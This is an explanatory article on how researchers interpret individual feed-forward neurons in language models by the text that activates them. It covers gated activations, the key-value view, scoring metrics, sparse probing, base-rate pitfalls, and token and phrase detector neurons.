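# What makes a neuron fire: studying language model neurons by the inputs that activate them

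## What is a neuron in a language model, and what does it mean to study it by its inputs?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Much of the computation happens in neurons, simple elements that each produce a number for every piece of text the model reads. Researchers call this number the neuron's activation and say the neuron fires when the number is high. To study a neuron by its inputs, they run a lot of text through the model, record the neuron's activations, and look for what the passages with high activations have in common. If a neuron fires on French text and almost never on anything else, "French" is a reasonable first label for it.

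The best-known early example predates the current kind of model. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network of 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for which reviews were favourable. They then fitted a classifier to the 4,096 values to separate positive reviews from negative ones. A simple classifier like this, trained to predict some property of the text from a model's activations, is called a probe. They trained theirs with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero, and in *Unsupervised Sentiment Neuron*, OpenAI's short account of the work, they recall noticing that the probe used surprisingly few units. On film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on just one of those units classified 92.30% of the test set correctly,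 against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues held it at +1 during generation, the network produced favourable reviews. At −1 it produced unfavourable ones, although some still contained positive sentences. This is a separate finding from the first, because a unit could track sentiment perfectly without influencing the output.

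Their network was recurrent. It read the text one byte at a time, and its units carried memory from each step to the next. The neurons in today's models are in a different part of the network and carry no such memory.

### Where the neurons are

Current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of layers modifies these vectors, and a final step converts them into probabilities for the next token.

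Two kinds of layer alternate in the stack. Attention layers move information between tokens, so the vector for "bat" can lose its animal sense if "baseball" came earlier. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each token separately. A feed-forward neuron can still respond to context, because attention has already brought context into the vector it receives. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

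The neurons are the elements of the hidden layer inside each feed-forward layer. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the plain form of the layer as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream for one token, the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ hold learned numbers, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. It is easier to see what happens one neuron at a time. For neuron $j$,

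$$a_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot x + b_j), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, w_{\text{out}}^{j} + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The dot product measures how well the residual stream matches the neuron's input weights. The function $\sigma$ converts this dot product into the activation $a_j$. The layer then multiplies the neuron's output weights, a vector as long as the residual stream, by $a_j$ and adds the result to the stream. The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, so even GPT2-medium, a small model by current standards, has 98,304 neurons.

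Most recent open models use a gated form, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights and multiplies their results. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the version called SwiGLU, without offsets, as

$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}^{j}\cdot x)\;(w_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot x).$$

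The gated layer has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same. The gated versions still predicted held-out text better, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 for SwiGLU against 1.677 for the ungated baseline. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, a variant with a different function on the gate.

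### Why a single neuron might mean something

It isn't obvious that one of these numbers should mean anything by itself. A property of the text could equally well correspond to some mixture of many numbers, that is, to a direction in the space they span. For the residual stream this is the natural expectation. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in compensation, and end up with a model that behaves identically, so no single coordinate has a special status. (That is the theory. In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally blames on Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.)

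The hidden layer is different because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have values 1 and −1 before the function, and $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the result is (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the directions of single neurons are special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for directions in such a basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to line up features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, with individual neurons.

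However, the same paper reports that clean neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as representing more features than there are neurons by encoding them in overlapping combinations of neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of polysemantic neurons rather than another name for them.

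Comparing training runs gives some evidence that the neuron directions matter in real models. Gurnee and colleagues took five copies of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random starting point. For each neuron in one copy, they searched each other copy for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens, then repeated the search with randomly rotated layers as a baseline. For 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, the correlation exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5, which suggests that a small share of individual neurons recur across runs. They acknowledge that there is no principled cut-off, and a neuron that appears in only one run could still have a clear meaning.

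### What counts as firing

With ReLU, it is clear whether a neuron has fired, because its activation is either positive or exactly zero, and at zero the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, so they could count the non-zero values.

GPT-2 uses GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Swish function in SwiGLU, also known as SiLU, is $z/(1+e^{-z})$. Both resemble ReLU but dip below zero for moderately negative inputs, GELU to about −0.17 and SiLU to about −0.28. Because their outputs are almost never exactly zero, what counts as firing is a matter of convention. A common convention is that a neuron fires when its activation is above zero, and its activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it fires. This causes few problems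 for an ungated GELU neuron, since its activation is positive exactly when the input to GELU is positive.

Gating makes it much less innocent. Here is what the SwiGLU formula gives for four pairs of inputs:

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

A threshold at zero misses the second case, where the neuron is strongly active and subtracts its output weights from the stream, but counts the fourth, where the gate is nearly shut. So there are at least three places to measure: the gate, the linear input, and their product. The product best fits the name "activation" because it multiplies the output weights. But in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) used the gate as the input side of Llama and Gemma neurons because its value is mostly positive and therefore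 simpler to analyse.

The choice matters more because the two sets of input weights usually differ in direction. Gerstner and Schütze found them close to orthogonal for most neurons in the 12 gated models they examined. In their case studies, though, both sets often matched the same concept, a pattern they call double checking. This is possible because two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Such a neuron gives a strong positive activation only when the input matches both sets of weights. Someone who recorded only one of the two matches would think the neuron responded to more text than it does.

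We also cannot always round the small negative values to zero. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights point away from the word "again". On the token "once", in a context where "again" could plausibly follow, the gate is weakly negative and the linear input is positive, so the activation is negative. Multiplying the output weights by this negative activation reverses their direction, which makes "again" more likely.

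### What activates it, and what it does

The same neuron shows why researchers describe what activates a neuron separately from what it does to the model's output. Its strongest positive activations are often on punctuation just before "meanwhile" or "instead". The neuron suppresses "again" there, which a list of those passages would not suggest. In another OLMo-7B neuron, the inputs and the output effect match much more closely. It fires where a review is about to begin, for instance on the line break after the description of an e-book, and its output weights promote the token "review".

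An input-side description comes from a neuron's activations on text, so it depends on which texts the researcher ran through the model. Researchers can get an output-side description from the weights alone by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest results and suppresses those with the lowest. This calculation is most trustworthy for neurons in the last layer. A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the model's output through the layers after it, and that effect may be quite different.

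A more direct test is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with zero or with its average to see how the output changes. Fixing the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 was a similar intervention.

### The key-value view

The most influential attempt to join the two descriptions is by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the layer as

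$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x\cdot K^{\top})\cdot V$$

which is the plain formula again without the offsets. Each row of $K$ is a key (a neuron's input weights) and each row of $V$ a value (its output weights). The form is almost that of an older design called a neural memory, which compares an input with stored keys and returns a weighted mix of the matching values. The only difference is that a neural memory normalises the weights to sum to one. Their conjecture was that each key matches a pattern in the text so far, and the corresponding value promotes the tokens likely to come next.

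To test the first half, they took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, ten per layer. For each key, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set. They gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activations to a graduate student in language processing, who had to find patterns that occurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, often a shared last word. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, the patterns were more often topics, such as television shows.

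This is good evidence that the strongest activations are not random, but weaker evidence that each neuron stands for one thing. The annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, and a single person labelled each key from the 25 examples that activated it most.

The evidence for the second half of the conjecture was weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a distribution over the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the next token in the key's top example. The agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose to 3.5%. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but still a small minority of neurons. The test is strict because it compares one token with one example. In the clearest cases the match is strong. For example, one value in layer 15 promotes "part", and 92% of its key's top 50 examples continue with "part". Geva and colleagues suggest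 that values in the lower layers may not be in the same space as the output vocabulary. If so, projecting them onto it would tell us little.

A single neuron rarely decides a prediction. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer as this kind of weighted sum, but the description fits gated models less neatly, because each neuron in them has in effect two keys and a negative activation subtracts the value. Voita and colleagues raise a different objection. In the OPT models, which are ungated, some neurons fire according to a token's position regardless of the text, so their keys have no textual pattern to match.

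## How is a neuron's response to a property of text measured?

Geva and colleagues started from a neuron and asked people what its top examples had in common. Researchers can also start from a property, such as "this word is a verb", and rank every neuron by how well its activations match that property. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) lists both as goals of the field. Starting from a property is easier to automate, because a computer can score every neuron once the text is labeled.

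Studies follow much the same procedure. Researchers choose a property, label tokens or whole texts as having it or not, and record every neuron's activations while the model reads the text. They use the activations and labels to score each neuron, then check the highest-scoring neurons on text that wasn't used to choose them. The check matters because a large model has so many neurons that a few will match any small set of labels by chance.

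In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) measured how neurons responded to over 100 properties of text in seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family. The smallest model has 70 million parameters (learned numbers) and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. The properties ranged from "is all capitals" to "is in French" and "is the name of a politician". The labels came from text-matching rules for capitals and LaTeX markup, an annotated corpus for grammar, and the database Wikidata for facts about people. Even simple labels involve choices. In LaTeX, they counted the tokens inside a subscript as part of it, but not the characters that open it, so their labels would count a neuron's firing on the opening brace as an error.

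### The scores

Write $a_i$ for the neuron's activation on token $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the token has the property and 0 if not. The simplest score is the difference of means,

$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N} a_i,$$

where $P$ is the set of tokens with the property and $N$ the set without it. For properties with several values, such as a verb's tense, Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, add up the absolute differences between all pairs of values. The score is very fast to compute, but it depends on the neuron's scale. If one neuron's activations are ten times as large as another's, so is its difference of means, even if both separate the tokens equally well.

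Pearson correlation removes the scale by dividing by the standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(a-\mu_a)(y-\mu_y)]}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_y}.$$

For a yes/no label, the correlation between the label and the neuron's activation is $r = d\sqrt{\beta(1-\beta)}/\sigma_a$, where $d$ is the difference in mean activation between tokens with and without the property, $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property, and $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the activation. Unlike the difference of means, the correlation therefore depends on how common the property is in the test text.

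In their later study of GPT2, Gurnee and colleagues used the share of the activation's variance that a label explains:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(a\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(a\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(a)}.$$

The score is one minus the fraction of the activation's variance that remains within the two groups of tokens, those with the property and those without it. It is 1 when the label predicts the activation perfectly. For a yes/no label, the score equals $r^2$, so it carries the same information as the correlation except for the sign. Several hundred of these tests were run on each neuron, with labels from the vocabulary (such as "contains a digit") and from spaCy, a program that tags words with their grammatical roles. A middling score is hard to interpret because the neuron may respond to other things as well, or it may respond only to the property but with very uneven strength.

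Precision and recall require a yes/no decision from the neuron, so one has to choose a threshold above which it counts as firing. Precision is the share of firings that fall on the property, and recall is the share of the property's tokens on which the neuron fires. With TP for correct firings, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \mathrm{RE}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,\mathrm{PR}\cdot\mathrm{RE}}{\mathrm{PR}+\mathrm{RE}}.$$

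F1 is more useful than accuracy when the property is rare. If 1% of tokens have it, a neuron that never fires is 99% accurate, but its recall is zero.

Other scores avoid the threshold by using only the order of the activations. To compute average precision, one ranks the texts from highest to lowest activation, computes the precision at each text that has the property, and averages the results. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020) ranks neurons by average precision, and *ExpertLens* (2025) calls a neuron an expert on a concept if its average precision exceeds a cut-off, using values from 0.5 to 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a random token with the property has a higher activation than a random token without it, so 0.5 is chance.

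A neuron can also signal a property with negative activations, as the gated neurons above do. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, therefore uses 1 − AUROC when the activations on the property's tokens are mostly negative. Some kinds of neuron have their own scores: mutual information with position for positional neurons, entropy over languages for language neurons, and predictivity for skill neurons.

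### Sparse probing

A property may be easy to read from two or three neurons together even if no single neuron tracks it well. Sparse probing tests for this with a linear classifier limited to at most $k$ neurons. This limit is strict, whereas the penalty used by Radford and colleagues only encouraged their probe to use few units.

Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because one layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 of them. That makes about 134 million possible pairs, and the number of combinations grows rapidly for larger $k$. Gurnee and colleagues therefore first kept the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference of means, then compared several ways of choosing among them. They ranked neurons one at a time, or trained a probe on all the candidates with a penalty on its weights and kept the neurons with the largest weights. They also used an exact search for the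 best subset, which had to start from only 50 candidates and often hit its one-minute time limit. For each method, they then trained a new probe on the chosen neurons and tested it on new text. The table gives the F1 scores for the best layer in each case, averaged over models and properties.

| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
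| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, the crudest method does as well as the one that needs the most computation. For larger numbers of neurons, the sweep started at $k = 256$ and repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retraining the probe each time.

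With $k = 1$, the probe is just a threshold on one activation. The result is easy to interpret because the classifier can't combine weak signals from many neurons or memorise much. Antverg and Belinkov show that a more capable classifier can score well even on poorly chosen inputs. They ranked the 768 values in multilingual BERT's representation of each word (not feed-forward neurons) by relevance to grammatical properties, then trained two kinds of classifier on the top-ranked values. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking, so accuracy alone did not show which ranking was good. They also trained the classifiers on random labels, one for each word, and found that the generally more accurate classifier was also better at memorising these.

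A high F1 at $k = 1$ shows that one neuron's activation is enough to separate the examples in the test set. If F1 is low at $k = 1 $ but high at $k = 3$, the property may be in superposition, or it may be a compound of simpler properties that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer.

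In the table's random row, probes on eight randomly chosen neurons reach an F1 of 0.755. Part of that score requires no information from the neurons, since a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.33 when a fifth of the examples have the property and 0.67 when half do. But 0.755 is higher than both, which suggests that information about many properties is widely available in a layer. For some properties, choosing the neurons barely helps. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) used neurons to detect false statements by medical language models, and the selected neurons beat random sets of the same size by less than 0.01 AUROC in all four comparisons (0.808 against 0.807 in one). In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), also on detecting factual errors, random sets scored higher on average than the top-ranked neurons in all three models.

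These results fit a failure that Gurnee and colleagues report. They hoped to find a neuron for false statements, but sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept improving until about $k = 1{,}024$, where it reached 90%. They suspect that even this large probe had picked up signs of an unexpected continuation rather than falsehood.

Another check is to repeat the selection on different parts of the data. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.67 to 0.76 between the sets chosen in different runs (shared items divided by all items in either set), against 0.003 to 0.005 for random sets. Its "neurons" are values in BERT's hidden state rather than feed-forward neurons, but the check works the same way. This stability shows that the selection was not noise, but other neurons might have done just as well, so a comparison with random neurons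 is still necessary.

### When the neuron's category is wider or narrower than the label

Precision and recall are also useful separately, because they show in which direction a label is off. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a toy example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. Here is how it scores against four labels:

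| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

(The table follows the definitions above. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they use the label to predict the neuron's firing rather than the reverse. Readers who compare papers should check which convention each one follows.)

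Low precision with high recall, as for "dog", suggests that the neuron responds to a wider category than the label describes. High precision with low recall, as for "animal", suggests a narrower one. A neuron for French nouns would show this second pattern for the label "French". Neither pattern is conclusive. A polysemantic neuron that fires on dogs and, for unrelated reasons, on tax forms would also have low precision for "dog", but a broader label would not fix that. Distinguishing this case from a wider category requires checking whether the false alarms have anything in common with the other texts that activate the neuron.

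### The negative examples decide the result

A false alarm can only show up if the test set contains the text that causes it. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians' names. If the negative examples are the names of other people, a neuron that fires on all political content, including "the Democratic Party", will look like a politician neuron, because the test set has no other political text. If the negatives are random tokens, few of them will be names, so a neuron that fires on any person will also score well. The negatives need to include non-politicians, political text that names nobody, and, in general, examples of whatever else the neuron might plausibly be detecting.

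The researchers designed their datasets to rule out some other explanations for a neuron's response. For verb tense, the negative examples were other verbs, so that a neuron that responds to all verbs would not be mistaken for a past-tense neuron. For numerators in LaTeX fractions, half of the negative examples were denominators. For facts about people, they recorded activations only on the surname, because a first name often reveals the person's gender.

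Probes can still mislead when the negative examples are too narrow. The athlete dataset contained names from five sports, so the negatives for hockey players were other athletes. The probes found neurons that separated the sports well. But when the researchers computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the supposed athlete neurons fired on anything to do with their sport. The hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada in general. The original negatives could not have shown this because they included no hockey terms and no Canadian text without athletes.

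### What averaging over a text loses

Some properties belong to a whole text rather than a token, so each neuron needs one number per text. For languages, programming languages and sources of text, Gurnee and colleagues used a neuron's average activation over a passage of up to 512 tokens. This average is the same for a neuron that fires moderately on every French token and one that fires four times as strongly on only a quarter of them, which could be a noun neuron. The researchers therefore looked at activations on individual tokens before calling any neuron a French neuron.

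Averaging also hides brief responses. A neuron that reaches 5 on one token of a 512-token passage and stays at zero elsewhere has an average of about 0.01. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* uses the maximum over the passage to keep such responses, but a single stray activation can decide the score. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) reads only the last token. Attention can bring information from the whole text to that token, but this method misses neurons that fire only on earlier tokens.

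No single way of pooling activations across tokens seems to be best for every property. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting environmental, social and governance content, using the activations of whole layers. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

### Rare properties and misleading test sets

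Even with well-chosen negatives, a test set usually contains a much higher proportion of examples with the property than ordinary text does, which can make a neuron look much more selective than it is. In the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, between 11% and 50% of the examples were positive.

Suppose a property holds for 1% of tokens, and a neuron fires on 90% of those and on 1% of the others. If half of the test set has the property, precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 99%. Now take 10,000 tokens of natural text. A hundred have the property, and the neuron fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 99 of the remaining 9,900. Only 90 of its 189 firings, or 48%, are on the property. In general,

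$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\beta\,\mathrm{RE}}{\beta\,\mathrm{RE} + (1-\beta)\,q},$$

where $q$ is the share of other tokens on which the neuron fires. When $\beta$ is small, even a tiny $q$ does a lot of damage.

Not every score registers the problem. If the neuron's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, the same neuron gets these results:

| Score | Balanced test set | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
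| Difference of means | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Share of variance explained | 0.80 | 0.42 |

The scores in the first three rows measure each group of tokens separately or compare the two groups, so the size of the groups does not affect them. The other four scores fall, but only if the researcher computes them on text with natural frequencies. Raising the threshold can recover some precision but usually lowers recall.

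Oikarinen and colleagues tested how 18 scores respond to missing and extra labels. They took labels that fitted their neurons well, then either deleted half of the positive labels at random or added random ones until there were twice as many. A good score should drop in both cases. Correlation, F1 and average precision reliably did, though average precision is borderline when the neuron is used to predict the label rather than the reverse. Difference of means, AUROC, accuracy, precision alone and recall alone did not. Most failures occurred when the property was rare.

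An example shows why this happens with the difference of means. If a neuron's activation is 1 on the 1% of tokens that have a property and 0 on all others, it detects the property perfectly. When half of the positive labels are deleted, the average activation on the remaining positives is still 1, and the mislabelled tokens make up only a small share of the negatives. The difference therefore falls only from 1 to 0.995, while the correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. This is consistent with the good results of the difference of means in sparse probing, where it was only used to pick candidate neurons for a given label, which is easier than judging whether the label fits.

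Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron with almost the same profile as the invented one. It appeared to detect the titles of papers on the preprint server arXiv, and it separated their tokens from non-title tokens with an F1 above 0.95. But when they counted its activations instead of comparing the two distributions, fewer than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which hardly affected the comparison because they are a small share of non-title tokens. "Title or heading" is therefore a better label for the neuron than "paper title".

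## Do some neurons detect single words and short phrases?

Single tokens are the easiest property to test. The tokenizer supplies the labels, so nobody has to decide what counts as a politician or a title, and a computer can check the whole vocabulary instead of a chosen list. Voita and colleagues did this for OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They reduced the computation by recording only whether each neuron fired, not how strongly, and they loaded one layer at a time, so even the largest model ran on a single GPU. They used over 5 million tokens of text from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and public code. To look for neurons that never fire, they added more text from these sources, along with parliamentary proceedings, legal texts, medical abstracts and Stack Exchange posts, bringing the total to over 20 million tokens.

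### Neurons that never fired

In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons did not fire on any of the 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues call these neurons dead and found them only in the first half of the network. Larger models had more of them, and in the layers with the most dead neurons, the other neurons also fired most rarely.

They explain this by how many properties each layer has to represent. Early layers mostly represent shallow properties, such as which word the current token belongs to, and these are few enough that a large model can reserve some neurons for a single property. Later layers represent finer differences in meaning, which far outnumber the neurons, so each neuron has to represent many of them and fires more often. The firing counts fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

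Silence on a sample also doesn't prove that a neuron can never fire. Suppose a neuron fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently each time. The chance that it stays silent for 20 million tokens is

$$(1-p)^{20{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-20{,}000{,}000\,p},$$

which falls below 5% only when $p$ is above about 0.00000015. That sounds negligible, but OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, and a neuron with this rate would have fired on about 27,000 of them. Tokens aren't independent either. A neuron that responds only to some language or file format missing from the sample will look dead however large the sample is.

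Voita and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and argue that it would support their explanation, since such a neuron would respond only to something very specific. But the explanation then fits both outcomes, so the dead neurons are weak evidence for it, and the neurons that do fire are more informative.

### Token detectors

To find neurons that respond to particular tokens, Voita and colleagues applied a rule with three steps:

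1. Keep the neurons for which five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of firings.
2. For each of these, list the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

So the neuron needs a recall of 95% on every listed token and a precision of 95% on the list as a whole. They measured precision on running text rather than on a balanced test set, which avoids the inflation described in the previous section. They left out the special token that marks the start of a text because it accounts for most of the firings of many neurons.

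The rule is strict. For example, a hypothetical neuron might fire 1,000 times, including 900 times on " weather" and 70 times on " Weather". If it fires on nearly every " weather" but only 60% of the capitalised ones, step 2 removes " Weather" from the list. The list then covers only 90% of firings, so the neuron fails the test, even though "weather" would be a good label for it. The number of neurons that pass therefore probably underestimates how many respond mainly to one word.

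In the 66B model, 5,351 neurons passed, or about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million. Most respond to variants of a single word. One neuron in layer 10 fires on "school" and "schools" with and without capitals, on "schooling", and on the fragment "chool". Another fires on "he", "him" and "himself". (Both lists have more than five tokens. This is possible because the limit of five applies only to the tokens that make up the bulk of the firings, and rarer variants can join at step 2.)

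Together these neurons detect more than 10,000 tokens, but no single layer detects more than 1,500. Each layer mostly detects tokens that no earlier layer does. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble in which each member handles a different part of the vocabulary. Models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer, whereas in smaller models the number rises with depth and then falls.

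They repeated the search for sequences of three tokens, with the same two thresholds but up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models again had more detectors, and the number of covered sequences jumped at 30 billion parameters. This result needs more careful interpretation than the single-token one. The rule doesn't require a neuron's sequences to have anything in common, so a polysemantic neuron could pass.

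OPT-350M did not fit this pattern. It had no dead neurons, and its firings were not concentrated on a few tokens. It also normalises the residual stream after each attention and feed-forward layer, while the other OPT models normalise before. Voita and colleagues suggest that this difference is the reason. They may well be right, but they had only one such model, and a proper test would compare two models that differ only in where they normalise. If they are right, this seemingly minor design choice can determine whether a model has token detectors.

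### Why a detector would suppress its own token

Earlier researchers who projected a neuron's output weights onto the vocabulary concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens, which the neuron promotes. Voita and colleagues also looked at the lowest-scoring tokens, which it suppresses. A "weather" neuron in layer 5 promotes the natural continuations " patterns" and " conditions". The tokens it suppresses most include several spellings of "weather" itself. For over 80% of the token detectors, the output weights point away from the tokens that trigger them, although those tokens do not always have the lowest scores.

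This makes sense because layers can only add to the residual stream. The stream starts with the current token's vector, and to remove it, a layer has to add a vector that points the opposite way. Researchers had usually assumed that later additions just obscure the current token's identity, but the detectors suggest that the model also removes it explicitly.

An unrelated vector would point away from the trigger about half the time, so 80% is a clear tendency, though not a universal one. Scores from the unembedding matrix are usually least trustworthy in early layers, where these neurons are, but that matters less here because OPT uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output. A negative score therefore means that the neuron subtracts from the token's original vector. Voita and colleagues inferred the effect from the weights and did not ablate the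 detectors, so we don't know how much of the token's identity the detectors remove or how much worse the predictions would be without them.

### Phrases share neurons

A language model's tokens don't always match units of meaning. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is not the sum of "social" and "security". Even a single word can be split, as when Pythia's tokenizer turns "Harvard" into "Har" and "vard" if there is no space in front of it. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) credits a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues with the idea that early layers combine such tokens into meaningful units, a process known as detokenization. That study found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which the model received as "Libert" and "arian".

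Gurnee and colleagues looked for such neurons in the Pythia models. They took the thousand most common word pairs in their test text and dropped pairs in which one word largely predicts the other. They then chose 21 pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "prime factors", "living room" and "side effects". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by something else, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by something else. They probed the activations on the last token of each passage.

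For every phrase, they found many single neurons that separated the positive examples from the negative ones almost perfectly. On a broader set of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fires on "prime factors" and also on "International Coven", the beginning of "International Covenant". In 16 of its 20 strongest examples from 10 billion tokens, it fires on a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would take it for a German neuron, even though it looks like a "prime factors" neuron on the probe's test set.

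A few of these neurons together can still identify a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer of Pythia-1B that all fire on "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on other text, sometimes more strongly, but that other text differs from neuron to neuron. Adding the three activations therefore separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data.

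For example, suppose there are nine neurons, each phrase activates three of them, and any two phrases share at most one. If "social security" activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, a later layer recognises it by counting how many of those three are active.

| Phrase | Neurons that fire | Active among 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| social security | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1, 4, 7 | 1 |
| living room | 2, 5, 8 | 1 |
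| side effects | 3, 6, 9 | 1 |
| credit card | 4, 5, 6 | 0 |

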